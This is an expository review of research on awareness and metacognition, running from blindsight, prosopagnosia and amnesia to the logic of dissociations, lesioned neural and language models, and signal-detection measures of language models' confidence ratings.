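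This cost him money. *Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) gives the stakes as 1 and 2. If 70% of answers are correct, always staking 1 earns an average of 0.4 per trial, and always staking 2 earns 0.8.

Persaud gives two reasons to prefer bets to verbal reports. People may not bother to say exactly how sure they are, or may fear the embarrassment of being wrong, but money gives them a reason to use what they know. Bets also avoid words such as "aware", which people understand differently. The wording of a question can matter a great deal. In 1911 Édouard Claparède described a woman with amnesia who pulled her hand away from him after he pricked it with a hidden pin. She denied remembering the pinprick, but when he kept asking, she said that one never knew who might have a pin in his hand.

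Asking people what they know can also change what they know. In a card game where two of the four decks lose money over time, players usually began choosing the good decks well before they were willing to bet heavily on them. When the experimenters paused the game every ten trials to ask players what they knew about it, the delay between choosing well and betting heavily disappeared.

But a low bet doesn't necessarily mean a lack of awareness, because many people dislike losing money more than they like winning it. Suppose losing £1 feels two and a half times as bad as winning £1 feels good. Someone who is right 70% of the time then expects 0.7 units of pleasure and 0.75 of displeasure for each pound staked, so they will always choose the lower stake, even if they know exactly how often they are right. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, found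 that changing the size of the stakes was enough to make people look more or less aware. They apply this to GY, whose 48% could have been higher or lower with different stakes.

The 48% is also incomplete without the share of his wrong answers on which he bet high. In the same 2007 study, healthy volunteers saw strings of letters that followed a hidden rule, then judged whether new strings followed it. They were right 81% of the time, and bet high on 45% of their right answers and 32% of their wrong ones. The researchers emphasised how rarely the volunteers bet high on correct answers, but the bets did carry some information about which answers were right. With two levels of confidence, those figures give an AUROC2 of about 0.57.

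Clifford and colleagues made a related criticism. Their signal detection model reproduced GY's results while using the same evidence for its answers and its bets. Persaud replied that if GY used the same evidence for both, he used it well for his answers and poorly for his bets, which is hard to explain if he was aware of that evidence. But loss aversion seems to me a fairly easy explanation, and the 2007 data can't rule it out.

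Dienes and Seth improved the design by having participants choose between betting on their own answer and betting on a random process, with no risk of losing money either way. More risk-averse people made lower bets in the ordinary betting task, but risk aversion had no detectable effect in the new design. Even when participants chose the random process, their judgements about the letter strings were better than chance.

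Persaud and colleagues tested GY again in 2011, comparing his two visual fields. He judged whether horizontal bars were in the upper or lower position, and the researchers made the bars much fainter in his normal field so that he would be about equally accurate in both, according to Discover magazine. He was right about 75% of the time in each field. Yet he reported awareness 43% of the time in his normal field and only 3% in his blind field, according to Michel and Lau.

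GY was as willing to bet on his answers in the blind field as in the normal one, so he seems to have known that he generally did well there. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely in the blind field, so he was worse at telling which answers were right. Neither difficulty nor a general dislike of losing explains the weaker match, since his accuracy and his willingness to bet were similar in both fields. The 2011 study is therefore much better evidence than the 2007 one. It still tested only one man, and Phillips notes that even in the blind field GY seems to have judged his own answers better than chance.

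### Poor sight or no sight?

Phillips thinks that GY consciously sees things in his blind field, but so poorly and strangely that he is reluctant to call it seeing. If so, his reports should depend on how the question is worded, and they do. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white stimulus at many positions and told GY to press a button when he saw something. He hardly ever pressed for stimuli in the blind field. When they instead told him to press if he was "aware of something", he responded across large parts of it.

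In another experiment, GY knew where a flashing black circle would appear. At two positions, he was right on 98% and 97% of trials and reported awareness on 65% and 62%. He said he was "seeing a lot".

Other experiments suggest why GY might usually deny awareness. He could tell red from blue 92% of the time, but only 48% of the time, about chance, when he opened his eyes after the colour had appeared. He was apparently detecting a sudden change and had no lasting impression of colour. He compared moving stimuli to "a black shadow moving on a black background". Phillips argues that one weak conscious signal and a strict criterion can explain all this without a second, unconscious signal.

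Michel and Lau accept that GY is sometimes aware of fast, high-contrast movement. They base their argument on faint stimuli that are stationary or slow. They also distinguish awareness that something appeared from awareness of what it was. A vague sense that something happened can't explain how a patient tells a vertical line from a horizontal one.

Both sides cite SL, a woman with blindsight whom Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested with a four-level scale of awareness. Phillips notes that SL rated as "weak experience" some answers she would have called guesses on a two-level scale, and that she did no better than chance when she reported no experience. Michel and Lau object that in four of the five tasks she performed at chance while reporting some awareness more than half the time. On trials of the orientation task where nothing appeared, she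 reported no experience 98.75% of the time. Her ratings therefore tracked whether a stimulus was present, which fits Michel and Lau's distinction, but they don't show that she was unaware of the stimulus's features when she identified them correctly.

The two sides also disagree about what equal accuracy shows. Phillips points out that a colour-blind driver can read a traffic light by the lamp's position, and so perform as well as other drivers despite having a different experience. GY might likewise apply a stricter criterion to the odd experiences in his blind field. Michel and Lau ask why a stricter criterion would affect his reports of awareness but not his willingness to bet. They add that healthy people find it hard to keep separate criteria for different locations, and that years of practice had not taught GY to judge individual answers well.

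This dispute rests on a disagreement about what a criterion is. Phillips thinks it governs what GY is willing to say about an experience he already has. Michel and Lau think there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level of activity in the visual system below which there is no experience to report. They note that neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, yet people do not have faint elephant experiences all day. Experiments on mice offer some support for a perceptual criterion. Altering activity in the primary visual cortex changed the animals' criterion with little effect on their sensitivity, and the alterations were too unpredictable for the mice to have adjusted their strategy.

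A perceptual criterion would also change how we interpret the unstable yes/no criterion. People normally say "yes" when they see something. If GY sees nothing, he must work out some other rule for when to say "yes", and that rule may keep changing. On this view the instability results from missing awareness, whereas Phillips takes it to be a reason why GY's sensitivity merely looks lower.

More yes/no data of the same kind will not settle the dispute, because a perceptual criterion and a reporting criterion can produce identical responses. Phillips has shown that denial under one form of question is poor evidence of complete unawareness. But general caution does not explain the 2011 results, and anyone who argues that GY is cautious in only one visual field must explain why his bets did not show it. Whichever side is right about his experience, GY has a deficit in awareness in the narrower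 sense of what a person can report or use.

### Recognising faces and remembering words

People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise familiar faces, though they can often recognise the same people by their voices. In 1984 Russell Bauer showed a man with this condition photographs of famous people and relatives. For each face, Bauer read out five names and measured the man's skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. The man did no better than chance at choosing the right name, but his skin conductance rose most for the right name on about 60% of the faces, where chance would be 20%.

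Reluctance to answer is a poor explanation for this, because the man failed even when he had to choose, unlike patients with blindsight, who pass forced-choice tests. De Haan, Young and Newcombe used another indirect measure with a patient known as PH, who sorted printed names into politicians and non-politicians. He was slower when a name appeared beside a face from the other group, although he could not say whose face it was.

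These results fit Schacter's suggestion that knowledge of faces can survive without reaching awareness. They may also mean that skin conductance and reaction times can detect traces of knowledge too weak to support a choice. Artificial networks with simulated damage can show a similar pattern without any separate system for awareness.

In amnesia, the usual indirect measure of memory is priming, the effect of an earlier experience on a later task that does not require recalling it. Graf, Squire and Mandler (1984) gave amnesic patients and healthy people a list of words, followed by the first three letters of each. When told to write the first word that came to mind, the patients produced as many words from the list as the healthy participants. When told to use the letters to remember the list, the patients did worse than the healthy participants.

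Both conditions used the same letters, so the difference came from the instructions. Caution might account for part of it, since people may decide not to write a word they don't recognise as coming from the list. But amnesic patients also tend to do badly when they must choose which of several words they saw earlier, even though they have to give an answer. As Schacter argued, they may lack a record of when and where they saw the word.

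### Testing for reluctance

One way to test for missing awareness is to ask for the opposite of the usual response. Persaud and Cowey (2008) showed GY a grating in the upper or lower part of one visual field and asked him to name the part where it was not. In his normal field, he got better at this as the contrast rose. In his blind field, at high contrast, he named the grating's actual location on 62% of trials, almost as often as when he was asked to name it (64%). *The nature of blindsight* (2022) presents his failure on this task as evidence that the information was unconscious.

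Phillips shows that a cautious observer could fail in the same way. Suppose GY named the part that gave the stronger impression unless he definitely saw the grating, in which case he named the other part. If his criterion for "definitely saw" were strict enough, he would almost never switch. The test therefore has the same weakness as asking him whether he saw anything, because both results depend on how strict his criterion is.

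Peters and Lau designed a bet that did not depend on people's criterion for betting high. Healthy volunteers judged the orientation of two stimuli, one of which was actually blank, and then had to bet on one of the two judgements. They could not bet low on both, so caution could not hide what they knew. Someone who judged orientation above chance but bet at chance would therefore be performing without awareness. Phillips reports that this pattern did not appear, and that people could bet above chance as soon as they could judge the orientation above chance.

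Michel argues in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* that many procedures are too reluctant to classify perception as unconscious. If GY can use information he is unaware of to choose between two intervals, he might also use it to choose between two bets. Answering and betting well on this test would therefore leave open whether the person was aware of anything. Betting at chance while answering well would still be strong evidence of missing awareness.

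## What a dissociation proves and what it does not

GY located bars as accurately in his blind field as in his normal one, but his bets distinguished his right answers from his wrong ones less well in the blind field. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when one ability is impaired and another is not. They use dissociations to argue that two abilities depend on separate processes, and many conclusions about awareness depend on whether that argument is sound.

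The textbook examples of dissociation come from reading. An English reader can sound out "mint", or an invented word such as "wint", from spelling rules, but must have learned how to pronounce "pint". Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes a brain-damaged patient, KT, who could read all the regular and invented words in a test but only 47% of the irregular ones. This is a single dissociation. Another patient, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation. The natural explanation is that readers have one module, or specialised part of the mind, for applying rules and another for looking up whole words, and each patient had lost one of them.

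### When one task is simply harder

A single dissociation can arise even if there is only one process. Suppose two tasks draw on the same ability, but a healthy person has a d′ of 8 on the easy one and 3 on the hard one. Brain damage then halves both. For someone with no bias towards either answer, the scores are:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Before damage | 100% | 93% |
| After damage | 98% | 77% |

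The patient now looks almost normal on one task and clearly impaired on the other, although the damage did the same thing to both.

A double dissociation, in which a second patient has the opposite deficit, makes this explanation much less likely, but it is convincing only if each patient beats the other at one of the tasks. Suppose patient A scores 90% on the first task and 70% on the second, while patient B scores 30% and 50%. They do better at different tasks, but A beats B on both, so B may just have more of the same damage. This can happen if performance on the first task survives mild damage and then collapses, while performance on the second declines steadily. Shallice, whose 1988 book is a standard account of these inferences, warned against taking such a pattern as evidence of separate modules.

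The inference also depends on the assumption that the effects of brain damage are local, meaning that the undamaged parts work as before. Farah points out in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* that researchers usually make this assumption. If the undamaged parts depend on signals from the damaged one, a patient's deficit may be poor evidence of what the damaged part used to do.

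### Why awareness studies match performance

Unequal difficulty is a bigger problem when one task is to judge one's own answers, because weaker evidence makes both tasks harder. An ideal observer's AUROC2 falls from 0.90 to 0.66 as d′ falls from 3 to 1. Damage that only weakened the evidence would therefore look like damage to self-knowledge.

The usual remedy is to make the task harder for the healthy person, or in the healthy part of the visual field, until accuracy is the same in both conditions. Any remaining difference in confidence then needs an explanation other than accuracy. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ is meant to correct for accuracy mathematically, but it relies on the bell-curve model and does not completely remove the effect of difficulty.

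The questions also have to match in their spread of difficulty, not just in average accuracy. Suppose a model answers two sets of two-choice questions, each with 75% accuracy. In the first set, every question is moderately hard, and an ideal observer's AUROC2 would be about 0.71. In the second, the model knows half the answers for certain and guesses the rest, and the AUROC2 would be 0.83. A researcher who compared an intact model on the second set with a damaged model on the first would find an apparent loss of self-awareness that came entirely from the choice of questions.

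Keeping only the questions that both models answered correctly makes their accuracy equal, but it leaves no wrong answers, so we cannot test whether a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Two ways for awareness to fail

If a dissociation passes these checks, the next step is to determine which of Schacter's two explanations fits it. His "first-order" explanation is that the general mechanism of awareness has failed or lost a connection, and his "second-order" explanation is that the information awareness depends on is missing.

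These labels are unrelated to type 1 and type 2 tasks. Both kinds of explanation are about why someone is unaware of what they know, so both concern something closer to the type 2 task. The names "general-mechanism account" and "missing-information account" are less likely to cause confusion.

Schacter set out the general mechanism in a model called DICE (Dissociable Interactions and Conscious Experience). The model has knowledge modules for words, concepts, spatial layout and so on, and an episodic memory system that records when and where things happened. Both can send their output to a conscious awareness system, and a person becomes aware of the information only if it arrives there. The awareness system feeds into an executive system, which starts voluntary actions. The modules can also affect speech and movement directly, so knowledge can show in behaviour without awareness. The system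 for skills and habits has no connection to the awareness system, so even a healthy person cannot become aware of what it holds.

Schacter was clear that a box labelled "conscious awareness system" explains nothing about how awareness arises. The model is useful because different kinds of damage to it should produce different patterns:

| What has failed | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| The awareness system itself | Awareness fails in every domain |
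| The link from one module to the awareness system | Awareness fails in one domain, but indirect tests show that the information it needs is still there |
| The information itself | Awareness fails in one domain, and indirect tests do not find that information |

Most patients do not fit the first row. People with amnesia can read, and people who have lost the ability to read can recognise faces. To choose between the other two rows, researchers need an indirect test of the specific information that the patient cannot report. For amnesia, they would have to show that a patient's behaviour reflects when and where an event happened. Schacter knew of no such result in 1990.

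One of his experiments shows why other indirect tests are inadequate. Healthy volunteers studied drawings of unfamiliar objects, some of which could not exist in three dimensions. While studying, one group judged which way each object faced, and another thought of a real thing that it resembled. Both groups later saw drawings for a tenth of a second each and judged whether each object was possible. The first group was right about 78% of the possible objects they had studied and 66% of new ones. The second group got almost no benefit from having studied the objects (76% against 73%), yet on a memory test they recognised 88% of the studied objects, against 69% for the first group.

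So the indirect effect and conscious recognition seem to use different information. If an amnesic patient showed the normal indirect effect, that would prove that some record of the object's shape had survived, but not that a memory of seeing the object had survived and failed to reach awareness. Similarly, a linear probe that finds something related to correctness in a language model's activations may not have found the information that an accurate report would need.

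DICE also predicts anosognosia when a damaged module loses its connection to the awareness system. That system normally receives only strong signals, so the disconnected module would seem idle, and the patient would be unaware of the deficit as well as of the surviving knowledge. More generally, Schacter suggested checking whether patients who miss their memory failures also miss other mistakes. If they miss only memory failures, monitoring has probably lost its connection to memory, but if they miss all kinds of mistakes, the monitoring system itself is probably damaged.

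If a language model's confidence didn't predict whether its answers were correct in history, arithmetic or translation, the cause could be a failure of some general mechanism. But a learned habit of writing "95%" after every answer would produce the same result, so a researcher would have to rule that out first.

### Covert recognition without an awareness module

Schacter's best evidence for a lost connection was covert recognition, in which people with prosopagnosia react in indirect tests to faces they cannot recognise. Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, argued that these patients have a damaged recognition system and that nothing has been cut off from awareness. They built a simple artificial network to recognise faces, then damaged the part that stood for visual processing. The damaged network showed covert recognition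 in three quite different tasks, although it had no awareness module to disconnect.

A neural network stores knowledge across many connections. After partial damage, the remaining knowledge may be too weak to produce the right name but strong enough to make some other task a little faster or easier. Bullinaria notes that several kinds of damaged network relearn old material quickly. Some patients with prosopagnosia likewise learn the true name for a face faster than a false one.

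Young and Burton (1999) replied in *Simulating face recognition* that this network could simulate only the data it was created for. They preferred a model they had helped develop earlier. In *Understanding covert recognition*, Burton, Young and colleagues changed only one set of connections in that model to reproduce the results of PH, the patient who sorted politicians' names more slowly when the wrong kind of face appeared beside them. This explanation is closer to a disconnection, and the model usually passed tests beyond its original purpose.

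In 1990 Sergent and Poncet described a patient, PV, who could not name any of eight faces shown together. When the experimenters told her that all eight people had the same profession, she said they were politicians, named seven and gave biographical details about the eighth. She said they were the first faces she had recognised in 15 years. When she later saw the faces one at a time, she could not recognise any.

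Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2024), in *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia*, got a similar effect by showing several photographs of the same person together. In the first session, their patient, Herschel, saw photographs of ten famous people one at a time and did not recognise six of the people in any photograph. When he then saw all the photographs of each person at once, he recognised three of the six, including King Charles and Paul McCartney. He never claimed to recognise an unfamiliar face, so he was not just guessing more freely.

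Results like these are hard to explain if an intact recognition system has lost its connection to awareness, because more photographs would not restore the connection. We would expect them if the recognition system is weak and sometimes gathers enough evidence to succeed. Pitcher and colleagues report that this second explanation became the more popular one. But a weakened connection that lets only strong signals through might also explain the results. The evidence therefore counts only against a complete break, which makes Schacter's best example considerably weaker than he thought.

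### Double dissociations without modules

Farah's network showed that one pattern of spared and lost abilities does not require an awareness module. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) challenged the stronger inference from double dissociations. It focused on two patients with reading problems. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

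Plaut used a network that had learned 40 words. It turned a word's spelling into a pattern of meaning and then into a pattern of sound, and a group of "clean-up" units repeatedly adjusted the meaning until it settled. Removing connections on the path from spelling to meaning harmed abstract words more than concrete ones, and removing connections to the clean-up units had the opposite effect, even though no part of the network was reserved for either kind of word.

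This happened because concrete words had more features of meaning. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, they could therefore make better use of the recurrent connections, which feed activity back for adjustment, so they depended less on the direct route. Both kinds of word used the same parts, but in different proportions.

Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". Plaut had damaged two places that did different jobs, and the double dissociation correctly showed this. It would have misled only someone who assumed the jobs were "reading abstract words" and "reading concrete words". The same mistake is easy to make with awareness. If damage in one place hurts accuracy and damage in another hurts confidence ratings, the two places do different things, but neither has to be a centre for self-knowledge.

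Bullinaria and his colleague Nick Chater had also damaged networks of their own. In large networks that spread the processing across many units, damage always affected irregular items more than regular ones. The opposite pattern appeared only in small networks, where losing a single unit could change an answer. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding this artefact can take tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task needs.

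But he found an exception when the irregular items are common and the regular ones rare. Items that a network sees often during training also survive damage better, so the advantage of being common competes with the advantage of being regular. General damage to a network with no modules can then produce a real double dissociation. The same problem could affect studies of language models, because their training text mentions some facts far more often than others.

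Chance can produce double dissociations too. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent ones from a network with a single mechanism, and argued that they were just the two ends of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher damages 1,000 copies of a network at random, and the difference between each copy's scores on two tasks follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 copies will score at least 20 points higher on the first task than on the second, and about 23 will do the reverse. If the researcher publishes one of each, the pair will look like a double dissociation, as KT and WB do.

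Dissociations are still useful evidence. Chater concludes that researchers must judge each one on its merits, alongside other evidence, because no general rule lets them infer the structure of the mind from a double dissociation. A single dissociation can be more informative than a double one. For example, Bullinaria's simple networks could easily lose the ability to read irregular words while still reading invented ones, as KT did, but they could not produce WB's pattern.

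### A network that bets on another network

In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) gave their model a separate monitor, unlike Farah and Plaut. One network learned to do a task, and a second network monitored the first and learned to place a high or low bet on its answers. With this model, they simulated cases in which people perform well but bet badly.

In such a system, the second network can bet poorly even when the first works perfectly, because it has learned too little about the first. A failure of awareness can therefore be a failure to learn, without any damage or broken connection. This is plausible in language models, because training to predict text does not directly reward a model for judging its own answers.

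The simulation shows that a separate monitor could produce these bets, but not that people have one. Clifford and colleagues reproduced GY's bets with a model that used the same evidence for answers and bets. When models with and without a separate monitor can both reproduce poor betting, researchers need an experiment in which the two kinds of model would produce different results.

### Lesions in language models

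Neuropsychologists have to wait for strokes and accidents, but anyone with a language model's weights can damage it wherever and as often as they like. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about a billion parameters each to see whether they would show the same symptoms as patients with aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage.

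Each layer of these models has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. The researchers chose one group of weights in one layer and set between a quarter and all of them to zero. They then gave the model short language tests. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 of the resulting texts for symptoms such as missing function words, invented words and unclear meaning. It also checked 6,000 texts from people, including 5,000 from patients with five types of aphasia.

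Feed-forward damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage did more harm to fluency and to the sound-like form of words. Overall severity was similar, with at least one symptom in 59.4% of texts after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The difference in symptoms remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, which serves the same purpose as matching performance. They acknowledge that the matching was imperfect.

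The damaged models did not look much like patients:

| Symptom | Human texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently. In a subset that clinicians had labelled, 50 of 306 human texts matched the pattern of a classic aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. Some of the repetition occurred because the software always chose the most probable word. But the lack of human-like syndromes suggests that they depend on how the human brain is organised, rather than appearing whenever a language system is damaged.

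*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention part, whose removal would make a model sound aphasic. A classifier trained on patients' speech guided the search, which succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts. Methods without that guidance succeeded in at most 10. Experts agreed with 90% of the labels that the classifier gave to the damaged models' texts. This result is compatible with Roll and colleagues' because it shows that aphasia-like lesions exist, while they measured what lesions typically do. Juola and Plunkett's problem applies here too, since the search selects lesions with extreme effects. The sets of heads for different types of aphasia also overlapped considerably, so they are poor candidates for modules.

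Making the prediction first gives better protection. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, compared 88 patients with a model that names pictures. The model has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word, so they predicted that the damaged model and the patients would make errors of meaning on the same pictures, but that errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat", would not match in this way. Across 175 pictures, six of eight kinds of response correlated moderately with the patients' (0.32 to 0.50), while sound-based word errors and unrecognisable invented words correlated only weakly (0.11 and 0.08). The results did not fit the prediction perfectly, because invented words that resembled the target also matched, and these too involve sound.

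These experiments concern language and did not collect confidence ratings from the damaged models. They show that researchers can test for dissociations in language models with far more lesions and better controls than studies of patients allow. They also show that a search through thousands of lesions can easily find a pattern that resembles a known syndrome.

### Conditions for a claim about a model's awareness

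A claim that a model's performance has come apart from its awareness of that performance is convincing to the extent that it meets these conditions:

1. Accuracy on the type 1 task is the same in the conditions under comparison, and so is the spread of difficulty.
2. The difference in awareness remains when the model becomes more or less willing to express high confidence.
3. If the claim is that the model has knowledge it does not report, that knowledge concerns whether its own answer is right. A classifier that sees only the question should not do as well.
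4. A different intervention has the opposite effect, and the result is not what a larger dose of the first would produce.
5. The researchers chose the intervention and the measure in advance, or repeated the result on new questions, and they report how many interventions they tried.
6. A simulated system that uses the same evidence for its answers and its confidence cannot reproduce the result.
7. Anyone who blames a general awareness mechanism has tested several unrelated domains and ruled out a fixed habit of reporting.

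## Confidence ratings from language models

Meta-d′ needs a task with two possible answers and many trials. People tire after a few hundred trials, but a language model can rate its confidence in 20,000 answers, each in a fresh conversation. Servajean and Servajean (2026) took advantage of this in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* to measure the M-ratios of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508.

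### Three models on two-choice tasks

In three tasks, each model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. The sentiment task had 20,000 trials per model and the others had 10,000, because a very high d′ takes more data to measure. GPT-5 could reason before it answered, while DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off.

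| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
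| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1, and chance is not a plausible explanation with this many trials. The usual interpretation is that between 10% and 35% of the evidence behind the answers was missing from the confidence ratings.

GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changes from task to task, but its AUROC2 ranges from 0.73 to 0.87. Its AUROC2 is higher for judging sentiment than for telling speech from writing, probably because sentiment is easier rather than because GPT-5 monitors itself better on that task. Across the nine rows, AUROC2 and d′ have a rank correlation of 0.9.

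The two measures can rank the same pair of results in opposite orders. DeepSeek has a higher AUROC2 on the sentiment task than Mistral has on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). With a d′ of 3.24, DeepSeek gets about 95% of the sentiment judgements right, and an ideal observer with that much evidence and a fine rating scale would have an AUROC2 above 0.90, well above DeepSeek's 0.80. Mistral had less evidence on its task, but its ratings used a larger share of it. DeepSeek's sentiment ratings are more useful for deciding which answers to check by hand, but they are not a sign of better self-monitoring.

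Coarse ratings also lower AUROC2. Outside the sentiment task, the models left parts of the scale unused, and Mistral at one point used little more than two of the five ratings. When most answers get the same rating, most pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, and AUROC2 counts each tie as half. Mistral's AUROC2 of 0.55 for missing words looks close to chance, but an observer with a d′ of 0.86 and a fine scale would reach about 0.64.

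Two things could bias these M-ratios in opposite directions. Some sentences are much easier than others, which tends to push the ratio up. Mistakes in the human sentiment labels would push it down, because some correct answers given with high confidence would be scored as errors. At 95% accuracy there are few real errors, so even a few wrong labels could matter.

### Raising the cost of a mistake

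In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and measured whether the criterion moved. These are the criteria for the speech-or-writing task:

| Model | First answer risky | No risk mentioned | Second answer risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

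A higher criterion means the model needs more evidence before it gives the second answer. GPT-5's criterion moved in the right direction in every comparison on all three tasks. The other two models' criteria usually did too, but by smaller amounts, and Mistral's did not move here when the second answer carried a risk.

On sentiment, GPT-5's criterion rose from 0.25 to 0.93 when the second answer was risky. If its d′ stayed at 3.24, it would wrongly give that answer on 0.5% of the sentences that called for the other answer, down from 3.1%. It would also correctly give the risky answer less often, on 75% of the sentences that called for it, down from 91%.

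A model could also give the risky answer less often by switching some of its answers at random. That would lower d′, because the model would switch as readily in strong cases as in weak ones. In 19 of 27 comparisons, d′ did not change significantly, so the models seem to have switched mostly in weak cases. To do that, they must have had some information that distinguished weak cases from strong ones, and the experiment revealed this without using confidence ratings. Most of the exceptions came from GPT-5, whose d′ differed by as much as 41% between versions of the missing-word task.

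In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) instructed two smaller models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to be cautious or bold before asking them factual questions. The instructions produced no graded shift in criterion. The cautious instruction made the models refuse 10.6% and 8.0% of the questions, respectively, and reduced their sensitivity. Size may not be the only reason for the difference from larger models, since these questions were open-ended and the criterion applied to confidence.

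Cacioli mainly wanted to know whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, acts like a change of rewards for a person. If so, it should move the criterion and leave sensitivity unchanged, but it changed both. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the area under the confidence curve rose by 0.07 to 0.15 while accuracy fell, for example from 59% to 34% in Llama-3-8B-Base. A model at a different temperature may write a different answer, so its confidence no longer refers to the same thing, whereas a person offered different rewards still judges the same picture.

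### A ratio of 1 for any model

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, put 8,000 factual questions to four open models at seven temperatures, producing 224,000 answers. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. In the first version of the paper, ranking the models by M-ratio gave exactly the reverse of their order by AUROC2.

An open question doesn't have two kinds of stimulus to tell apart, so the calculation treated right and wrong answers as the two kinds. It sorted answers into eight groups by confidence, counting the upper four groups as one response and the lower four as the other. It derived d′ from how often right and wrong answers fell in the upper half, and meta-d′ from the finer groups within each half.

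Both numbers therefore measure the distance between the same two curves, one for the confidence of right answers and one for that of wrong answers. Suppose the curves are bell curves of equal width, with their centers 2 standard deviations apart and the dividing line midway between them. Then 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones lie above the line, which gives a d′ of 2. The finer groups also fit a d′ of 2, so the M-ratio is 1.

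Suppose the curves are only 0.4 standard deviations apart, so that confidence is nearly useless. The shares become 58% and 42%, d′ and meta-d′ are both 0.4, and the M-ratio is again 1. The ratio can differ from 1 only if the curves differ in width or shape, or through random error. Cacioli found a rank correlation of 0.95 between the four published ratios and the relative widths of the models' curves.

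The second version, from July 2026, replaced the M-ratio with the metacognitive information ratio, and the ranking turned round:

| Model | Answers marked right | M-ratio (first version) | Information ratio (second version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 43% | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 43% | 1.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54% | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60% | 1.05 | 0.14 |

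Mistral had gone from the worst of the four models at self-monitoring to the best, on the same answers. By then, *Before You Interpret the Profile* (April 2026) had already cited the original result, the "fully inverted rankings", as a finding.

### Right answers marked wrong

The second version reported a new finding that the more accurate the model, the less informative its confidence. Cacioli treated this cautiously because there were only four models, and suggested that a weak model makes obvious mistakes with low confidence, while a strong model's remaining mistakes are near misses that are hard to catch. Another possible explanation is that the marking software rejected more correct answers from some models than from others.

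The software accepted an answer if it matched an entry on a list, or if a measure of text similarity reached 0.85. If the list contained only "Canberra" and the model wrote "Canberra, Australia", the similarity would be 0.59 and the software would mark the answer wrong.

Errors like this do more than lower the accuracy score. Take a model that gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and suppose that the software marks 30% of the right ones wrong, whatever the model's confidence in them:

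| | Perfect marking | Faulty marking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked right | 70 | 49 |
| Share of these with high confidence | 86% | 86% |
| Answers marked wrong | 30 | 51 |
| Share of these with high confidence | 20% | 47% |
| AUROC2 (two confidence levels) | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The model and its confidence are the same in both columns. If a second model gave the same answers in fewer words, it would lose fewer of them, and its self-knowledge would seem better. A researcher could easily mistake this for a dissociation between ability and self-knowledge. The inverse relationship did replicate on a separate set of 3,000 questions, but the same software marked those too, so the replication would not have exposed the mistake.

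*LLMs as Signal Detectors* used answers from three of the same models, and a human check of 1,200 of the marking software's decisions found that it had missed 30.1% of matches. Incomplete lists of accepted answers caused 57% of the misses, and wordy answers caused 32%. Cacioli argued that this lowered all the scores together and left the order of the conditions intact. That holds only if every condition loses right answers at the same rate, which is doubtful when the models write in different styles. Faulty marking could therefore explain some of the inverse relationship.

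The argument against using M-ratio on open questions still holds, because it concerns how M-ratio is calculated, not how answers are marked. According to the second version, two of the original findings also held under the new measure: confidence is more informative in some fields of knowledge than in others, and it stays about equally informative when moderate changes in temperature alter accuracy.

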